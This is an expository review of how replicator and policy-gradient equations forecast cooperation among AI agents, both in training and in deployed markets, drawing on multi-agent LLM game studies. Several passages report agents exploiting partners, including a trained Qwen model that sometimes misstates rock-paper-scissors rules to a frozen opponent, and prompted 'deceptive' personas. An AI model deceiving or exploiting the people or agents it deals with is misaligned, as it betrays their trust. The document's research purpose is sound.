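The replicator equation treats the probability of cooperating in each situation as a separate variable. In a network, the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations, so learning in one changes behaviour in others. Let situation $s$ arise with frequency $d_s$, and let $\Delta_s$ be the payoff advantage of cooperating there. For a one-round game in each situation, policy gradient gives

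$$\dot L_s=\sum_{s'}K_{ss'}\,d_{s'}\,x_{s'}(1-x_{s'})\,\Delta_{s'},$$

where $K_{ss'}$ measures how far a parameter change that raises the log-odds in situation $s'$ also raises them in $s$. With separate logits, $K$ is 2 within a situation and 0 between situations, which gives the earlier equation.

Sharing across situations can remove the slow start. Suppose two agents play the standard game in two equally common situations, cooperating 99% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. If $K$ is the same for every pair of situations, learning in the second situation reduces cooperation in the first about 19 times as fast as learning in the first does. An analyst who modelled only the first situation would greatly overestimate the delay before cooperation falls.

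Language models can carry learned strategies over to new settings. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards that expressed moral preferences, and found that some of the strategies they learned generalised to other matrix games. The same kind of training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on purely numerical games cut harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%, but only when the games were repeated public goods games.

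### Behaviour inherited from earlier training

A language model's earlier training makes some behaviours more likely than others before reinforcement begins. The replicator equation can take any starting probabilities, but it assumes that payoffs alone determine which behaviour grows. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that reinforcement on mathematics usually amplified one of the solution formats a model had learned in pretraining. That assumption failed in a model with a billion parameters, where reinforcement amplified solutions in ordinary language even though another format was initially more accurate.

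Developers often preserve old habits on purpose, with a penalty that grows as the model's choices move away from the original model's. This *KL penalty* can be added to the forecast. If the original model cooperates with probability $x_0$ and the penalty has weight $\tau$, the rest point of a one-round game satisfies

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}+\frac{u_C-u_D}{\tau}.$$

For $x_0 = 50\%$, this reduces to the earlier formula for Boltzmann exploration. In the standard game with τ = 1, a model that originally cooperated 90% of the time would settle at 64%, compared with 23% for one that started at 50%. With τ = 0.2 it would settle at about 5%, so a weak penalty preserves little cooperation.

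The starting rate also depends on the prompt. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of language models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Averaged over six two-action games, showing a model more past rounds reduced its cooperation at every post-trained stage. In six of the seven families, the reduction was larger than in the raw model. An analyst should therefore measure the starting rate with as many past rounds in the prompt as the agents will have in training.

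### Adaptation within a conversation

Language models can change their behaviour during a game without changing their parameters, because each choice depends on the text so far. The replicator equation assumes behaviour changes only through learning updates of a known size. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) switched an opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that language models responded within a few rounds.

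Such adaptation can look like the collapse the equation predicts. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) follows two language models through a 30-round game without messages. Each reacted to the other's latest defection, but one returned to cooperation as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. To distinguish this from learning during training, an analyst can start a new conversation with the same parameters. If cooperation returns to its old level, the conversation caused the decline, not training.

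### Sequential social dilemmas

Researchers had trained networks in social dilemmas well before language models could play them. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced *sequential social dilemmas*, in which cooperating or defecting takes a long series of moves. In one of their games, two deep Q-learners gathered apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. They learned to use the beam more often when apples were scarce.

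Altmann and colleagues describe how to reduce such a game to an empirical payoff table by classifying whole learned policies as cooperative or defecting. A replicator equation for this table describes selection between finished policies. It doesn't describe training, because policy gradient adjusts thousands of small choices about movement rather than switching between two complete policies.

Later work has mostly looked for ways to prevent defection. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, had two agents harvest a shared tree with 16 apples under disruptions. They scored past runs by how well the group's welfare held up and learned a reward function that favoured the better runs. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own exhausted the apples less often.

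### Language models trained in repeated dilemmas

Two recent studies trained language models by reinforcement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used ten-round games with the standard payoffs. The actions were labelled A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. The study used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each game's return with the average return of similar games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used 20-round games with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Its training algorithm was PPO, which limits how far each update can change the model.

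| | Model and algorithm | Opponent | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, GRPO | Current copy of itself | Some | Close to none | Several models |
| Piche and colleagues, variant | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | Current or earlier copy of itself | Some | None | 3 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, PPO | Separate learner | High | None | 5 |

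In the first two rows, "some" means that the average reward began above 1 point, the reward for mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues included a KL penalty, but it wasn't strong enough to preserve cooperation.

These outcomes agree with the replicator equation for single actions, but neither team made such a forecast before training. The agreement is also weak evidence for the equation, because any theory in which agents learn to avoid dominated actions predicts the same end state. Only the path to that state and its timing could distinguish the replicator equation from the policy-gradient equation.

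The models could also see earlier moves, so replicator dynamics could forecast the spread of whole strategies too. In the earlier table, tit-for-tat needed a share of only 1/17 to spread when matches lasted ten rounds on average. The forecast would therefore have been lasting cooperation if the untrained models had behaved like tit-for-tat, but defection if they had cooperated unconditionally. Their initial cooperation rate is not enough to tell which case applies.

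A forecaster can measure how strongly the untrained model retaliates. Let $r$ be how much more often it cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. In the standard game, an agent that cooperates with probability $x$ gains $4-x$ points when its partner cooperates in the next round. If the partner, which cooperates with probability $y$, reacts only to the agent's last action and the agent itself doesn't react, learning at first favours cooperation when

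$$\gamma\,r\,(4-x)>1+y.$$

For agents that almost always cooperate, $r$ must exceed about 0.74 at the discount factor of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues used in training. A model that cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation and 50% of the time after defection falls well short of this. The condition ignores the last round, where retaliation is impossible, and gives only the initial direction of learning.

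Piche and colleagues also trained models in two negotiation games, where the Qwen models briefly earned more than they would have from greedy play, then collapsed to playing greedily. The two-action equation for a prisoner's dilemma can't produce a rise followed by a fall. The negotiation games allow many possible proposals, and the models may have learned to make sensible ones first and to demand everything later.

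In one of the negotiation games, the same team trained a Qwen model against a frozen opponent, GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the trained model began to exploit this opponent, sometimes by misstating which hand wins in rock-paper-scissors. Because the opponent never learned, the forecaster would need only one learning equation, but would have to measure how the opponent responds to messages as well as moves.

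### Learners that anticipate one another's updates

All the equations so far assume that an agent takes the other's current behaviour as given when it updates. Some algorithms drop this assumption and aim to influence what the other agent learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. The best-known early example is LOLA, published by Foerster and colleagues in 2018. Instead of its payoff $V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B)$ against B's present parameters, agent A tries to improve

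$$V_A\!\left(\theta_A,\ \theta_B+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_B}{\partial\theta_B}\right),$$

its payoff after B's next learning step of size $\eta$.

Anticipation alone doesn't favour cooperation. In the standard game without memory, B gains more by defecting the more A cooperates, so an A that foresees B's next learning step has an extra reason to defect. With memory, A can give B a reason to cooperate by retaliating against defection, and LOLA agents playing each other learned tit-for-tat. However, LOLA needs to know the other agent's learning rule, and Piche and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

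They instead adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. An *advantage* is how much better an action turned out than the agent's average. Writing $A_t$ and $B_t$ for the two agents' advantages in round $t$, the method replaces $A_t$ in agent A's update with

$$A_t+\beta\gamma\,B_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k.$$

The added term reinforces actions that help B if earlier rounds went well for A, and actions that hurt B if they went badly. This rewards reciprocity, which the ordinary update does not do directly. The weight $\beta$ has to be large enough to matter, but when it was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves.

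Trained this way, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.96 points a round against itself in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without the added term. It cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. One of eight runs in this game was unstable, and two of eight runs in each of the two negotiation games ended at the level of greedy play. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. The method requires access to both agents' rewards during training, and competing developers might not share these.

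Shaping can also make a learner worse off. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one Gemma model to influence another that learned in the ordinary way. The shaping model saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the other had updated five times. It eventually earned 3.96 points a round out of a possible 4, while the ordinary learner earned 0.10 because it was cooperating almost constantly with a defector. The result was similar whether the learner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Two ordinary learners still ended in mutual defection when one of them was given extra information about past play.

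The single-action equations rule out this outcome, because the ordinary learner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting. The slow start may partly explain it. The shaping model first kept its partner cooperating and then gradually reduced its own cooperation. Once the partner rarely defected, policy gradient would have been very slow to bring defection back. When Garcia Segura and colleagues instead raised the shaping model's own reward for mutual cooperation to 6, both models learned to cooperate in every run.

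Agents can also learn to influence one another without an algorithm designed for it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The models chose each move based on the whole history of the game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn memory-one strategy, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Across ten runs with each of two algorithms, the learners learned to cooperate with each other. When they trained only against other learners, or were told whom they faced, they ended up defecting against each other.

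Weis and colleagues used separate experiments to trace how the cooperation arose. An agent trained against varied opponents learned to work out a good response during the game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to exploit this flexibility by pushing the first agent into cooperating on unequal terms. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

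Here the agents learn quickly by adapting within a game, and slowly through parameter updates that shape how they adapt. A replicator equation with one cooperation probability per agent includes neither the fast learning nor the random opponents. It would predict defection in every version of the experiment, which would be wrong for the version with mixed opponents.

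## Forecasting for AI agents that are already deployed

After deployment, the mix of agents in use can change even if each agent's parameters stay fixed. The replicator equation then describes selection instead of learning, where $x_i$ is the share of users who run agents of type $i$ and $f_i$ is those agents' average payoff against the current mix. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated generations of agents and suggested that the step from one generation to the next could represent either some users choosing new agents because their peers are doing better, or providers changing the prompts or base models of agents that underperform.

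### From switching users to the equation

Suppose each user occasionally compares results with a randomly chosen user and may copy that user's type of agent. A common model of this choice is the *Fermi rule*, in which the user copies with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the other user earned and $\beta$ is how strongly users react to the difference. At $\beta = 1$, a user copies someone who earned half a point more 62% of the time and someone who earned half a point less 38% of the time.

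Users move from type $j$ to type $i$ and back again. Subtracting one flow from the other leaves $x_i x_j \tanh[\beta(f_i-f_j)/2]$. For small payoff gaps this is close to $x_i x_j\,\beta(f_i-f_j)/2$, and adding up over all types $j$ gives

$$\dot{x}_i = \frac{\beta}{2}\,x_i\,\big[f_i-\bar f\,\big],$$

with time measured in comparisons per user. This is the replicator equation again, now with a unit of time that depends on how often users compare agents and how much they care about the result.

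### A forecast from a tournament

The forecaster defines the types, plays them against each other to measure a payoff table, runs the equation and repeats it from different starting shares. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, provide a table that suits this. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, 25 strategies for each. ChatGPT-4o turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds in 20 tournaments. The neutral strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones, so a first forecast can leave them out. These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies:

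| | against aggressive | against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

If $x$ is the share of cooperative agents, their advantage is $1.17x-0.26$, so they spread once they exceed 22% of the population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies give a threshold of 9%. When Willis and colleagues had each model criticise and rewrite its strategies, both models' cooperative strategies earned more than the others against both types of opponent. The equation then predicts cooperation from any starting mix that includes some cooperators.

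Willis and colleagues ran a *Moran process* instead of the replicator equation. In each step, an agent chosen with probability proportional to its payoff replaces a randomly chosen one with a copy of itself, until only one attitude is left. With just 12 agents, chance matters a great deal. In the outcomes reprinted by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), with ChatGPT-4o's rewritten strategies, aggressive agents took over in 19% of runs that started with four agents of each attitude and in 49% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents. The replicator equation rules out these takeovers.

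The payoff table accounts for both numbers. The other agents earn about $\gamma = 1.13$ times as much as the aggressive ones in every mix. For a constant ratio, the chance that $a$ aggressive agents take over a population of $N$ is

$$\frac{\gamma^{a}-1}{\gamma^{N}-1},$$

which is 19% for $a = 4$ and 49% for $a = 8$. With 120 agents, two thirds of them aggressive, it would be below 1%. The replicator equation is therefore a reasonable model of a market with many independent users, while a platform with a dozen agents needs the finite-population calculation.

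### The same tournament with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the protocol with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He used three styles of prompt: a direct request, a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation, and the request to criticise and rewrite. He ran the 12-agent process 500 times in each of 48 conditions. When each type of agent started in equal numbers and there were no mistakes in play, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two.

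His payoff tables can also be used for a replicator forecast of a population with only aggressive and cooperative agents. In nine of the 12 combinations, the cooperative agents earn more whatever the proportions of the two types. The table compares some of these forecasts with his runs, which also included neutral agents.

| Model and prompt style | Cooperative share needed to spread | Runs won by aggressive agents, starting with 8 of 12 |
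|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | any | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | any | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewritten | any | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scenario | 23% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 28% | 65% |

If payoffs had no influence, aggressive agents would win 67% of these runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their share of wins rises from 12% with the direct prompt to 59% after rewriting, because rewriting improved the aggressive strategies. With the direct prompt, its cooperative agents earned 58% to 89% more than its aggressive ones against the same opponent. After rewriting, they earned only 6% to 14% more. A forecast that gives only the direction of change would miss how much this advantage shrank.

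Giving each action a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake made the aggressive agents win more often in all 12 combinations that started with equal numbers. When they started as the majority, they won 52% to 77% of runs.

Outcomes also varied a lot by provider. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that Chinese models from different labs diverged. Zúñiga Bolívar cautions against treating the provider as the cause, because each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, and Google's two models differed substantially from each other.

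### Agents that read programs or exchange messages

The types can also differ in their goals. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave the Kimi-K2 model one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helps. The agents submitted programs that could read the opponent's program. Each pairing had 10 runs of 10 stages. The programs played a 10-round game in each stage, and the agents could rewrite them between stages.

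In the Coin Game, where players gain a point for each coin but hurt the other player by taking coins of the other's colour, the replicator equation led to plain payoff-maximisers from every mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the starting shares decide the outcome. (The paper prints the equation without the bracket around $f_i-\bar f$. In that form the shares don't keep adding up to 1, so it is safer to copy the version above.)

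*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* used a similar method with Gemma-3-12B and three personas: neutral, benevolent and deceptive. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers flipped 10% of actions. They resampled the games 2,000 times and solved the replicator equation for each payoff table. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples, an all-deceptive one in 26% and an all-benevolent one in 21%. With messages, deceivers died out, and an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples.

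The payoff table shows why resampling matters. Benevolent agents have the highest average payoff against every opponent, so a single run of the equation would predict that they always win. They earn at least 0.23 points per round more than deceivers do, but only 0.01 more than neutral agents do when the opponent is neutral. They take about 18 units of time to grow from 10% to 90% of the population when they replace deceivers, and about 150 when they replace neutral agents. The prediction that deceivers will disappear is safer than the prediction that neutral agents will.

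### Models that don't follow their payoffs

A selection forecast assumes that payoffs change how many agents of each type there are, while each type keeps behaving as it did in the tournament. Two experiments give reasons not to expect a single model to become less cooperative wherever the equation favours defection.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played 10,000 games of ten rounds in five languages, each model against itself. Multiplying the payoffs changes only the speed of the replicator equation, but it has a larger effect in a finite population that follows the Fermi rule. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 1-point advantage multiplied by 0.01 hardly affects whom agents copy, but multiplied by 100, it makes them almost certain to copy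 the agent with the higher payoff. Han and colleagues calculated that always-defect would nearly take over a population of 100 as payoffs grew.

The language models' pooled results moved in the opposite direction. At factors of 0.25 and above, 26% to 31% of the language models' play most resembled always-defect, compared with 45% to 100% in the finite-population model. None of 80 alternative settings for the finite-population model reproduced the direction of the pooled results. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 accounted for most of the trend. Grok's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% across factors, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%.

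Han and colleagues warn that "the gap is descriptive and not a test of one against the other". The finite-population model describes competition between strategies, whereas the experiment didn't replace models that earned little. The result therefore doesn't refute selection forecasts, but it affects how to measure their payoff tables. An analyst can safely multiply a measured table by ten if the agents are fixed programs, but has to rerun the tournament at the scale used in deployment if they are language models that see the numbers.

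*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which ran 3,950 games with five production models. In each game, six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ended below 120 units, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. Contributing benefits the group only when that probability is above one half, yet four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although doing so could only reduce the units they kept.

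When asked separately, several models correctly said which choice had the higher expected payoff, but this hardly affected how they played. Most models contributed much less at zero risk when told that only their own cash mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. If agents like these became less cooperative as a group, it would probably be because users replaced them or someone changed their instructions.

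### Whom users compare themselves with

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which of the models they tested would spread if users copied higher earners, and found that the answer depended on population size. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. In a group with five agents that contribute 20 each, this leaves the fund at 118, just short of its target. If the group then has a 90% risk of losing its remaining units, Qwen's expected payoff is 2.2 units and the others' is 2.0. In a group of six agents that contribute 20, each keeps 20 units.

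If that one table is the whole population, Qwen looks like the best model and spreads. If users also see results from other tables, its 2.2 units look very poor. Huynh and colleagues used payoffs measured at mixed tables and found that selection favoured Qwen in a population of six. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

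Another result from the Gemma-3-12B experiments needs the same care. In a four-player public goods game with messages, a lone deceiver earned 7.13 points a round while its three benevolent partners earned 1.38 each. This difference shows who does better within the group, but to forecast a large population, the analyst has to compare the deceiver's 7.13 points with what benevolent agents earn in groups without a deceiver.

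A large population of agents can still become mostly selfish. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a selfish or collective attitude, and could copy one another's choices. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three social dilemmas. When agents played in groups of 64 instead of 4, populations tended to end up mostly selfish, with low total payoffs.

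Part of the reason is that larger groups make defecting more profitable, as in the earlier public goods game. In Willis and colleagues' version, an agent that contributes 1 point loses 0.5 points overall in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Retaliating against one defector among 63 others is also harder. They call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it identifies where imitation leads but not how long a real market would take to get there.

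### Changes that invalidate the payoff table

The equation can't produce a type that starts with a share of zero, so it can't predict the arrival of a new model. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative agents needed a share of 22% to spread, while GPT-5.4 Mini's could spread from any share. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT-4o coded all the strategies in the 2025 study. If a provider replaces the model behind an existing product, payoffs can change suddenly even if no users switch. The forecaster then needs new matches pairing the updated type with itself and with every other type.

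A prompt can have as large an effect. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) found that a brief reminder to optimise total payoff across rounds made several reasoning models reciprocate more. A prompt's label doesn't reliably predict its effect. In the payoff-scaling experiment, Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative" at every scale, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. It is better to define types by the exact model and prompt and then measure what they do.

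Types may also adapt to each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o to classify the programs that their agents wrote after the first stage, and it labeled only 9.9% as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. The payoff for a pairing therefore includes several stages of adjustment to one opponent, and it may not hold in a mixed population, where the agents would have adjusted to other programs. An analyst can check for this by running a few mixed populations and comparing each type's earnings with the average calculated from the payoff table.

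### When buyers reward something else

Even a perfect payoff table can give the wrong forecast if users choose agents for reasons other than payoff. Suppose that in the ChatGPT-4o example, cooperative agents cost their users the equivalent of 0.5 points more per round. Their advantage becomes $1.17x-0.76$, and the share they need to spread rises from 22% to 65%. $f_i$ should therefore account for everything that drives adoption, including price.

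Selection can also change a trait that does not affect payoffs. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026), 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with slightly different prompts sold answers to arithmetic questions. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token of output cost 1 unit. At first, the average agent used 309 tokens and lost about 209 units a round, enough to exhaust its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. After 25 rounds, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

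This market didn't penalise wrong answers, and the agents weren't told how they were paid. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. The correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82. Cooperation could decline in the same way if cheaper or faster agents happened to be less cooperative, even in a market that rewarded cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a social dilemma, so this is untested.

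### Testing whether adoption follows payoffs

The replicator equation makes a prediction about adoption that an analyst can check with market data. For any two types,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}=k\,(f_i-f_j),$$

where $k$ is the same for every pair. Suppose one type earns 0.4 points more than another, and the ratio of their users doubles in three months. For a pair with a gap of 0.2 points, the ratio should grow by about 41% over the same period. If a change in the mix reverses a payoff gap, the trend in adoption should reverse too.

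A match would still be weak evidence if the better-earning agents were also cheaper or more heavily advertised. Records of individual switches would help, because they show whether users moved to types that had earned more for others. An experiment would be more convincing. For example, a platform could show some randomly chosen users what other agents had earned and see whether they switched differently from other users.

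The analyst also needs to know how agents would have changed without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a second market that fined wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. But in a control market that replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it could mean that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful. An analyst who compared only accuracy before and after would have attributed all 57 points to selection, but the fined market ended only 27 points above the control. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control and, according to Pilgrim and colleagues, acknowledge that their results could partly reflect a bias in how new agents write strategies.

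Each market also counts as roughly one observation, however many agents it contains. In eight of the ten markets that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, so 20 similar agents were hardly independent evidence.

None of the studies in this section compares a forecast with real adoption data. Willis, Zhao and colleagues cite one case in which deployed systems damaged a shared resource. Crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down. This resembles defection in a common-resource game, but it doesn't test a replicator forecast. A test would need records of how many crawlers limited their requests over time, what restrained and aggressive crawlers each obtained, and whether operators changed their settings in response.
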